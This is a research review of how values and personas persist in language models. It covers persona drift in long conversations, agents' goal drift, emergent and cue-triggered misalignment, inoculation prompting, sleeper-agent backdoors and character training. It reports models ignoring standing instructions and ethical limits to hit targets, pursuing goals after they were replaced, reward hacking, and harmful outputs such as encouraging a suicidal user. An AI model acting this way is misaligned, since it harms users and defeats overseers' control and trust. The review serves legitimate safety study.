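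### Could another instruction redirect a prompted value?

These results suggest that a prompted value can be strong when active, but that its strength depends partly on the model's willingness to follow the prompt. That same willingness might lead the model to act against the value when it gets a different instruction. For example, a model might be very kind to customers because its system prompt tells it to be, then become harsh when a later message tells it to play a ruthless negotiator. A model trained to be equally kind would have less reason to change.

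This is an inference, because the researchers did not test conflicting instructions after prompting a value. There are also reasons to doubt it. Developers often train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, so stronger compliance could protect a prompted value from users while leaving it exposed to whoever writes the system prompt. In the jailbreak test, the user's request agreed with the system prompt, so the results don't show which of them a model would obey in a conflict. Trained values were also vulnerable in that test, since the models' refusals came from training and most of them gave way once the researchers strengthened the common direction.

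An experiment could test the inference by comparing trained and prompted values of equal strength. For example, further training might make one copy of a model act benevolently in 90% of cases, and a system prompt might do the same for another copy. Researchers would then give both copies the same opposing instruction, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. If the trained copy fell to 80% and the prompted copy to 50%, the prompted value would be easier to redirect. To find out whether compliance was the cause, researchers could repeat the test while weakening the common direction. If it was, the prompted copy should become less benevolent even without an opposing instruction, and the opposing instruction should have less effect on both copies.

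Prompted values can also go wrong without an opposing instruction. The conference slides for *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* give the example of Grok, a chatbot that praised Hitler after its system prompt told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The case shows that a short instruction can have effects far beyond its literal meaning, though it doesn't reveal what happened inside Grok.

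### One direction for each value

The method assumes that a value corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations. A direction is easy to add or subtract, but this assumption may be too simple. The researchers also trained a standard classifier to recognise expressed values from activations. The classifier was highly accurate, but steering with its direction had less effect than steering with the difference in means (+1.72 against +2.41 for trained values in Qwen2.5-7B). Several directions can therefore carry information about the same value but differ in how much they influence behaviour.

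A direction can also mix values. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) examined whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic good. Moral value influenced the models' judgements of the other two too much, relative to human norms. Removing the activation vectors associated with morality corrected this. A vector for benevolence might likewise contain a general sense of "good" that affects unrelated judgements.

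Much of the evidence also depends on GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the original answers and judged the answers to the dilemmas. If it counted frequent use of the word "success" as a sign of achievement, the prompted vectors would appear stronger than they are. Other models' judgments of the dilemma answers agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini's, although the overall trends were similar. The models studied had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the separation between trained and prompted values may be greater or smaller in the largest current models.

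The experiments mainly measure how strong a value is when it is active. The vectors came from answers to a single opening message, so they don't show whether a value persists in later turns, and averaging over a whole answer hides when the value became active. The researchers did not train the models further to see which kind of value would survive.

A prompted value is also only one kind of context-activated value, the kind activated by an instruction to have it. A model that warns a user about a dangerous dose because the question mentions the dose is responding to context too, but this method would count its concern for safety as trained because the system prompt was empty. Training can even tie a behaviour to an arbitrary cue, such as a particular phrase. This method would count that behaviour as trained if the phrase came in the user's message and as prompted if it came in the system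 prompt, although in both cases the behaviour was learned in training and triggered by the phrase.

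## Persona drift in long conversations

A value can shape a model's first reply and have no influence on its twentieth. Researchers mostly study this as persona drift, in which a model moves away from its usual persona during a conversation even though nobody has told it to change. There are two main explanations. The persona may weaken gradually as the conversation gets longer, or the current context may displace it, as when the model adopts a different manner to suit a grieving user or a long debugging session.

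Both explanations can fit the same conversation. Suppose a model's closeness to its usual persona is 10 while it helps with code, and falls to 4 over six increasingly emotional messages. The user then asks for help with a spreadsheet. The score should return to about 10 straight away if the messages displaced the persona, but stay near 4 if they wore it away. Another test is to use meaningless text of the same length, which gives the model no other manner to adopt.

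The difference matters in practice. Shorter conversations would protect a persona that wears away, but displacement could happen in the first few messages.

### Fading instructions

Early work suggested that personas weaken over a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, the researchers replaced one message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates how likely a text is to be French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on.

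They suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so as other text gains weight, the system prompt loses it. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of the weight stayed nearly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

The researchers then artificially increased this share from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This reduced drift, and so did repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, though both methods lowered accuracy somewhat on a test of general knowledge. The result doesn't prove that falling attention caused the drift, because increasing attention to an instruction would probably help whatever the cause.

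They also found that the chatbot gradually adopted the other speaker's instruction, which fits displacement better than fading. For example, a chatbot talking to a relentlessly joyful partner would tend to become more joyful itself. If its own instruction had only faded, it should have gone back to its default manner.

The idea that instructions gradually lose their effect is still current. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an argument by Patel and colleagues that attention lacks "executive control", the ability to focus harder on a task as distractions build up. But several newer measurements do not show a steady decline. In *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off during conversations instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal made it level off lower.

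*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether seven models kept following a user's rule as a conversation got longer. The user stated a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that never mentioned the rule but invited longer answers. On average, the share of replies that both did the task and kept the rule hardly changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. However, the models differed greatly. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures and did 10 percentage points worse at turn 12 than at turn 3.

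Zhu and Yuan also asked each model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the rule. The models could do so in 70 of the 79 failures, so they had rarely lost the information. But a direct question is a strong cue to recall a rule, so this doesn't show that the rule was active while the model wrote its answer.

The content of the added text can matter more than its length. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models eight formatting rules and a routine debugging task. Some sessions also included descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools. In those sessions, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but the model included a required incident number every time. For two other models, Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with others of similar length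 that were unrelated to cloud operations. He attributes 62% to 100% of the extra text's effect to its content.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* found the opposite gap between bans and requirements in single prompts, where instructions to avoid something held up best. Imitation might explain the difference, because in a long session the model can copy the required number from all its earlier replies, while a ban leaves nothing visible to copy. Gamage's rules concerned only formatting, so a ban on deceiving people might not fade in the same way.

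### The Assistant Axis

These studies tested instructions in a prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined whether models also drift from the helpful persona that post-training gives them. They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with a list of 275 roles, ranging from consultant and editor to ghost and leviathan. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model judged which answers actually played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. They then calculated

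axis = (average activation as the usual Assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

Han and colleagues used the same difference-in-means method for values. A reply's position on the axis is how far its activation extends in that direction, so a higher position means the model is more like its usual self.

The axis seems to reflect a real division among personas. The direction in which the role vectors varied most was similar to the axis (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model). Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster were at the other. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to claim a human life story or invent a new name for themselves.

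Part of the axis probably comes from pretraining. The researchers added the axis to two models that had not been through post-training and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models became more likely to describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe a religious purpose.

### Which conversations moved the models

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had another AI model play the user in 100 conversations in each of four domains, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with coding or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three models tested showed this pattern, whichever of three AI models played the user.

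The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's next reply. They converted 15,000 messages into numbers representing their meaning and used these to predict both the reply's position on the axis and how far it had moved since the previous reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in movement.

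This pattern favours displacement. If each emotional message wore away a little more of the persona, knowing that a message was emotional would help to predict the movement. It would be less useful for predicting the position, which would also depend on how many such messages had come before. The figure of 0.10 is weak evidence on its own, though, because under displacement the movement depends on the previous message as well as the latest one, and there may be little movement to predict in a conversation that stays on one subject.

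Lu and colleagues point out that what a user writes depends on the conversation so far, which is a confound. A user who pleads with the model at turn 12 may be reacting to a persona that has already drifted, so the message would predict the model's position without having caused it. Some of the messages' predictive power may also come from the large differences between domains, since any measure of meaning can distinguish a coding question from a confession. A cleaner experiment would put the same final message after different conversations.

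In one case study, ordinary requests partly restored Qwen's Assistant persona. A prompt had moved Qwen far from that persona by making it play a broker of illegal financial information. The user then asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen's position gradually returned to the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but when the user next asked for help with a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs and helped in the other half.

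A model can leave the Assistant persona without losing good values. In another experiment, the researchers asked models to play a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. Models that were further from the Assistant in the first turn gave harmful answers more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

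Drift can do serious harm. In a conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen told a simulated user with worried relatives, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Llama encouraged another simulated user who expressed suicidal thoughts.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to hold a model near its usual persona. Activation capping sets a minimum position on the axis and corrects any activation that falls below it:

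*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis (scaled to a length of 1) and τ is the minimum. The product *h* · *v* is the activation's current position along the axis. Suppose that *h* is (3, 4), *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 5. The position is 3, which is 2 below the minimum, so the formula adds 2 along the axis and the activation becomes (5, 4). The second number stays the same because the axis has no component in that direction. If *h* were (7, 4), the position would already be above the minimum and nothing would change. Ordinary steering would push the activation in both cases.

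The researchers calculated the positions of a large sample of answers, some in character and some not. They got the best results by setting the minimum at the 25th percentile, which was roughly the usual Assistant's average position. They applied this minimum at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to elicit them by assigning the model a persona. It hardly changed performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

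A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers, because without capping these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. If a model gave harmful answers to 80% of them, capping would reduce that to about 32%. The researchers chose the capping settings partly based on results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

The 60% figure is weak evidence about drift in long conversations, because the prompts assigned a persona at the start. The evidence on drift comes from a few case studies that the researchers replayed with capping. With capping, Qwen stopped encouraging one user's delusions, and Llama recognised another's distress. However, the replays kept the users' original messages, and real users would have responded differently to the new replies.

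A cap also preserves whatever the usual persona is like. If post-training had produced an Assistant that flatters people, capping would tend to keep it flattering.

### Long coding sessions

The coding conversations in that study had at most 15 turns, while real coding agents can work for thousands of steps. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, tested how sessions that long affect a model's manner. They collected 57 real sessions from volunteers and used one, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, to compare 23 models.

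At 12 points in that session, the researchers copied the context and asked the model a question in the copy, so the question could not affect the session. The main questions concerned the model's view of itself as a programmer, such as its favourite programming language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). An answer such as "I don't have preferences" scored high, and a plain "Python" scored low.

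The same models also answered the questions after meaningless filler text that matched the real session in length and turn structure. The researchers measured drift as the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. Drift was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83.

This comes close to the cleaner experiment, because the question is the same and only the preceding text differs. The filler was equally long, so length alone cannot explain the gap. Text from unrelated sessions, or from real sessions in shuffled order, had a similar effect to the original, so the models seem to have responded to real agent work in general rather than to one session's history.

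The timing is also evidence against the persona wearing away gradually. Across the 57 sessions, drift was already present at the earliest checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the software shortens earlier context to save space, did not reliably remove the drift, which changed by an average of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

The size of the drift is much less certain than its timing. The main judge measured an average drift of 0.165 points for one model across all 57 sessions, but judges from five model families disagreed even about whether the average was positive or negative. They agreed more about which models drifted more. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

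Imitation may explain part of the result. Claude had written the replies in the session used for the 23-model comparison, so models from other companies were continuing Claude's work and may have copied its manner, much as Li and colleagues' chatbot adopted its partner's.

Ding and colleagues reversed the drift by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and then demonstrated a one-line computer command. Scores rose close to the maximum for nearly all the models they measured, including those that had hardly drifted.

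That last detail suggests a general reset rather than a repair of the original persona. When the researchers tested four other output formats, a placebo exchange with the same structure but no persona content restored compliance just as well. The reminder also practically determined the answer to the main questions, since a model that has just read that it has no preferences is unlikely to name a favourite language.

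The scores measure how a model speaks, which can change while its values stay the same. A model that names Python as its favourite may still report every failed test. The sessions did make Anthropic's models break an instruction to give only a single command more often, and they made several other models write much longer answers. But Ding and colleagues did not test whether a model became less honest, for example by no longer mentioning a file it could not open.

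### Drift in simulated societies

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) directly studied values in simulated societies. They created about 1,200 personas from participants in the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The personas held nearly 3,900 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age.

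Another model judged which values each persona expressed. The table shows the results under the stricter of two scoring rules.

| Model | Showed assigned values in first two conversations | Same, without demographic details | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

From the start, more than half of the personas failed to show their assigned values, and few changed afterwards. Measuring only drift would therefore have made the personas look stable, even though most of them consistently expressed the wrong values.

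The low drift rates come from an undemanding test of persistence, though. Conversations averaged fewer than ten turns, and each agent started each later conversation with a summary of its earlier ones, including its reflections on its own values.

Removing details such as age, religion and occupation seemed to help, perhaps because the models had been following stereotypes based on them instead of the values in the prompt. But the test without these details used only 82 personas, spread evenly over the possible combinations of values. The full sample contained more people with moderate values, which the models found hard to maintain, so this difference may explain part of the improvement.

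Personas with a persuasive style also had 3.3 to 5 times the odds of not showing their assigned values, compared with personas with the comparison style. Because the researchers assigned styles at random, the style itself probably caused the difference, although the judge may have found persuasive writing harder to classify. Atif and colleagues suggest that the aim of winning an argument competed with the assigned values.

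### Agents whose task competes with a standing goal

This kind of competition resembles goal shielding in people, where an active goal makes competing goals harder to bring to mind. AI agents are a closer comparison, because they often have a standing instruction and a task that conflicts with it.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated share portfolio. In the hardest version, the system prompt set a lasting goal of reducing carbon emissions but told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to switch back to reducing emissions while messages from clients and colleagues urged it to keep pursuing profit. Most of the models drifted more after a longer profit phase. They were worse at selling the polluting shares they already held than at avoiding new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and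 barely drifted, even after more than 90,000 tokens.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift mostly fell well below its original level, which counts against the idea that an instruction loses its effect with distance. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift then increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copies random strings cannot buy or sell anything, so a high drift score here may reflect a breakdown rather than a change of goal. Most of the correlations that support the copying explanation were also not statistically significant.

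Newer models resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the old GPT-4o-mini. But when the newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued its behaviour, even though the original goal was still in the system prompt. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test.

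The same tendency to continue can make an agent persist with a goal after it has been replaced. After 15 steps of another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from making a profit to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

These results look more like imitation than goal shielding. Shielding depends on commitment to an active goal, but the agents that inherited a drifted portfolio had only read a record of another agent pursuing the rival goal.

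The pattern is different when the competing value comes from training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another. One such rule was to skip a security check to make a payment system faster. In some runs, the code included comments in favour of the opposite value. GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run with these comments. It broke the rule far less often when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

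Here GPT-5 mini's concern for security behaved like a context-activated value that was strong when active. It had little effect on this task until the comments raised the issue, and then it overrode an explicit standing instruction. Some of the comments were orders, so the agent may partly have been choosing between two instructions. But obedience alone wouldn't explain why comments favouring security worked so much better than comments pushing the other way. Not every agent favoured the safer value. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke a privacy rule when comments argued that complete user records were more useful.

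Performance targets create a conflict closer to those in the human studies, because the agent's task competes with an ethical or legal limit. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), violation rates across 12 models ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models violated such limits in at least a quarter of cases. When later asked to assess their actions, some models judged them unethical, so they could apply the relevant value even though they had not acted on it during the task.

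The value may never have become active, as goal shielding would predict, or the target may have outweighed it. The honesty test by Ren and colleagues leaves the same two possibilities open. Asking the model for a judgement afterwards cannot show which occurred, because the question itself brings the value to the model's attention. Zhu and Yuan's request to restate a rule had the same problem.

Reminders during the task might be more informative. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes "behavioral state decay", in which a requirement or an earlier discovery stops influencing an agent's next decision. It proposes a separate memory agent that tracks such information and interrupts only when it seems relevant. This improved performance on long tasks, which suggests that some failures happen because a requirement is inactive when the agent decides. However, the tasks did not involve a conflict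 between a moral value and a reward, and a reminder might help much less when an agent is already aware of the value and acts against it.

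## Training experiments that leave behaviour dependent on cues

The drift studies didn't change the models' weights, so they can't show how well a value survives further training. Experiments that change the weights can, though most of them teach a model a bad behaviour and then test where it appears. In several, the behaviour nearly vanished from ordinary tests but returned when a prompt resembled the training data.

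### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained them further on a fairly small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't requested and wasn't warned about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

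A common explanation is that the training changes the model's persona. In the human writing that models learn from, someone who quietly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways too, so a malicious character fits the examples well. The original tests support this explanation, because training on the same code did not produce general misbehaviour when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

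In early experiments, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave bad answers about 20% of the time in the standard test, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled a coding task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between misbehaviour that appears everywhere and misbehaviour that needs a cue from the training data. The researchers tested three remedies that others had proposed, and found that each could remove most of the misbehaviour that appears everywhere while leaving some that depends on a cue.

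### Bad behaviour that needs a cue

The first remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write thousands of recipes, in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it eight questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. The model gave no bad answers to the ordinary versions, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The rate was 4.3% for the question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for the one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner.

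A fishing trip gives an assistant no reason to treat its user worse, so the cue is clearly incidental. An ordinary safety test would probably miss its effect. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats, so the good and bad examples had nothing in common. They tested the models with and without a system prompt that told them to write their answer inside a Python template. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time without the template and 25.0% of the time with it. Cutting the insecure code to 20% only lowered the rate with the template to 22.3%. GPT-4.1 gave bad answers more often with the template, at 31.2% and 43.3% for the same two mixtures.

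The researchers suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by changing its general tendencies or by learning a tendency tied to features such as a code template. Mixing in good chats plausibly favours the second, because a generally malicious model would predict the good chats badly, whereas a model that is malicious only around code would fit both halves of the data. This data rewarded the model for keeping its good and malicious tendencies separate, unlike the training in the cheese mazes.

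The second remedy is to train on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models already trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful chats. The rate of bad answers fell to nearly zero without the template and to 0.41% with it, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o with the template.

### Prompts that excuse the behaviour

The third remedy is inoculation prompting. Developers add a sentence to the training examples that explains the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out when they use the model. The idea is that training is then less likely to change the model's general character.

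The legitimate reason given for a request in training can become a cue for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues reused the examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on them still behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave bad answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with a note about preparing a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%).

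The most extreme case used 90 innocuous answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in a distinctive format. After training on these and 3,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when a question asked for that format. As a remedy, the researchers trained ten models with the added sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the sentence, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the sentence was present, the rate was close to 100% among the nine models in which the remedy had worked. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates, although it means the opposite, so the models seem to have responded to the words more than to their meaning.

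With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different excuse suppressed the persona in every run, and only wording very similar to that excuse brought it back.

Training methods closer to those companies use also reduced the problem. Under the training prompt, GPT-4.1 trained on another model's false answers to trivia questions gave bad answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When it was trained on its own false answers, the rate was 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, removing the written reasoning from the training data raised the rate from 3.1% to 6.3%. Anthropic, which uses inoculation prompting to train Claude, has reported that the technique cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a more realistic setting, but those tests did not include the training prompt.

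### Why the cue-bound form might last longer

These experiments show that a behaviour can have very low reach and still be strong when active. A tendency that appears in fewer than one in 250 ordinary answers can appear in a quarter of answers when a template is present, despite the model's earlier training to help people. The misbehaviour was also broad, since models given the template gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

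The evidence that cue-bound behaviour resists training better is limited. The 0.41% figure comes from eight questions, with 100 answers to each in each of three training runs, so it represents about ten bad answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the template. The cue-bound form also started from a higher rate, so a gap would remain even if neither form was more resistant. For example, if later training had divided the original study's rates of 65% with the cue and 20% without it by 150, it would have left 0.43% and 0.13%. The actual gap was wider, which suggests some extra resistance, but ten answers are too few to say how much.

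A 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, described by Dubiński and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. The models had learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and had become broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

The later training may have failed to remove the cue-bound form simply because it didn't include the cue. Helpful chats contain few Python templates, and chat-like prompts contain few agentic tasks, so nothing corrected the behaviour in the situations where it appeared. A direct test would add the same number of good examples with the cue. If the bad behaviour then disappeared as quickly as the general form had, the explanation would be a gap in the training data and not any special toughness. A 2024 experiment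 on "sleeper agents" suggests that some cue-bound behaviour is tougher than this. Researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave on a trigger, and under some conditions the behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it. (Reinforcement learning has a model try out answers and strengthens whatever scores well.)

### From bad behaviour to good values

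These are all bad behaviours in models that researchers trained for the experiments, and they conflict with the models' earlier training. Good values mostly agree with that training, so a model is less likely to confine them to one context. The results therefore apply to honesty or kindness only by analogy.

The Anthropic study is the closest to a direct case, because its safety training taught good behaviour as well as removing bad. The good behaviour appeared in chats but was much less reliable in agentic work, as shard theory would predict. However, the models were already misaligned, so the result doesn't show how far the effects of safety training would have spread in an ordinary model.

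A good value could become tied to an incidental cue if the two always occur together. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models pick up the value or the cue. They showed nine models between 5 and 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which each option combined a value with a surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first. The test question then swapped the features, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that puts justice first.

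The models followed the value only 30% of the time, and none reached 50%. More examples made no difference. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the figure to 25%, and an explicit instruction to follow the value raised it only to 33%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Both predictions fit the user's past choices, because formality explained those choices exactly as well as harm avoidance did. The benchmark shows that models tend to follow the surface feature when the evidence is tied. Human participants identified the value-aligned option 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred, so it is unclear whether people would do better on the same task. The models were older ones, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They inferred the pattern from examples in a prompt, so the benchmark doesn't test what they would have learned from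 training on the same choices.

An OpenAI experiment that did change the weights had a more encouraging result. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations in which they rewarded beneficial behaviour. The model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health than a model given the same amount of training without those conversations, and significantly better on 14 of them. For example, on a test of avoiding cheating in impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.40 and the comparison model scored 0.14.

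Good behaviour that a model learns in one setting can therefore spread to others, just as training on insecure code made models malicious in other settings. The poisonous fish recipes may have had a narrower effect because the training data also included thousands of safe recipes that contradicted them, so the model learned to treat the two differently. The insecure code on its own had no such contrasting examples, and the health conversations may not have had any either. If this explanation is right, developers should worry most about training data that rewards a value in one format and its opposite in another.

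### Training in one value changes others

Training that instils one value may also instil others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of three open models separately on each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy, creativity and deception. For each value, they collected pairs of answers in which only one answer expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that answer. They then had the models write about 212 political issues and measured how often the intended value appeared.

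| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Mistral, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1, instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Base models have had no post-training, while instruct models are finished assistants. In the base models, a prompt to express the value had no effect before training but a large effect afterwards, so much of what the training added appeared only with such a prompt. The training may also have taught these models to follow system prompts in general, which would produce the same pattern. In the instruct models, training without the prompt barely raised the figures. The training was fairly light, and another model identified the values in the text, so a subtle influence could have gone unnoticed.

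The side effects were easier to see. Training for justice also brought out fairness, and training for honesty brought out respect and transparency. Models trained in empathy, honesty or legality refused more harmful requests, while those trained in creativity refused fewer and were less safe on this test than models trained in violence or deception. Training in any of the 15 values made the models' tone more empathetic and validating, which Arora and colleagues regard as a step towards sycophancy.

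Flaws in the data may explain some of this. Human reviewers found empathy in only 38% of the sampled answers that were supposed to express it, so the empathy models were partly learning something else. The violence set had only 637 examples, which may be why its effects were so weak. Still, an experimenter who trains a model to be more honest and tests only its honesty could easily miss a change in how readily it flatters people.

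### Character training against system prompts

The activation measurements by Han and colleagues raised the possibility that an opposing instruction would redirect a prompted value more easily than a trained one. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) ran the closest available test in *Open Character Training*, but they studied character training, which aims to instil a whole persona instead of a single value.

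The researchers wrote short constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and secretly malicious ones. A larger model answered prompts in character, and they trained a smaller model to favour those answers over its own. They then trained the smaller model on its own writing about itself, such as imaginary encyclopedia entries and conversations between two copies in the same persona. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and compared the results with models given a persona only through a system prompt or steering.

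The test added instructions to break character, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier trained on answers from all the methods then predicted the persona. System prompts were especially fragile, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and character training did best on average.

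In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply and the character-trained model continued when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the training on self-written text, the scores were 0.66 to 0.84, because the models more often imitated the first reply. This training can therefore reduce the imitation that seemed to explain some of the drift in long conversations.

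The comparison is somewhat biased against system prompts. A model told to act sarcastic is playing a role, so it is obeying correctly when it stops on request. A system prompt that said the persona was permanent might have done better. Most of the personas are also styles, and the classifier could recognise a poetic answer but did not measure whether the model had become less honest. The result shows that trained styles are harder to dislodge than prompted ones in small models, which makes it more plausible that the same is true of values.

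### Does character protect against harmful training?

The opposing view is that sensitivity to context, which has so far looked like a weakness, protects a model's character. A model that understands what kind of situation it is in could attribute bad training examples to one task without concluding that it is a bad assistant.

Early in 2026, researchers tested this with the 11 personas that Maiya and colleagues had trained. They fine-tuned each persona's version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the original model, separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. (They also tried insecure code, which had little general effect.) Each model then answered eight general questions 50 times per run, or 1,200 answers across the three runs. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a score of 30 or below as critically misaligned.

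The original model gave such answers 7.0% of the time. All 11 character-trained versions did better, with rates from 4.4% to 6.0% and average scores around five points higher. Training on the humour constitution gave the most protection. The researchers pointed out that under this constitution, the model is meant to judge what each situation calls for. They argued that character training in general teaches this skill, because it applies each trait to many different situations.

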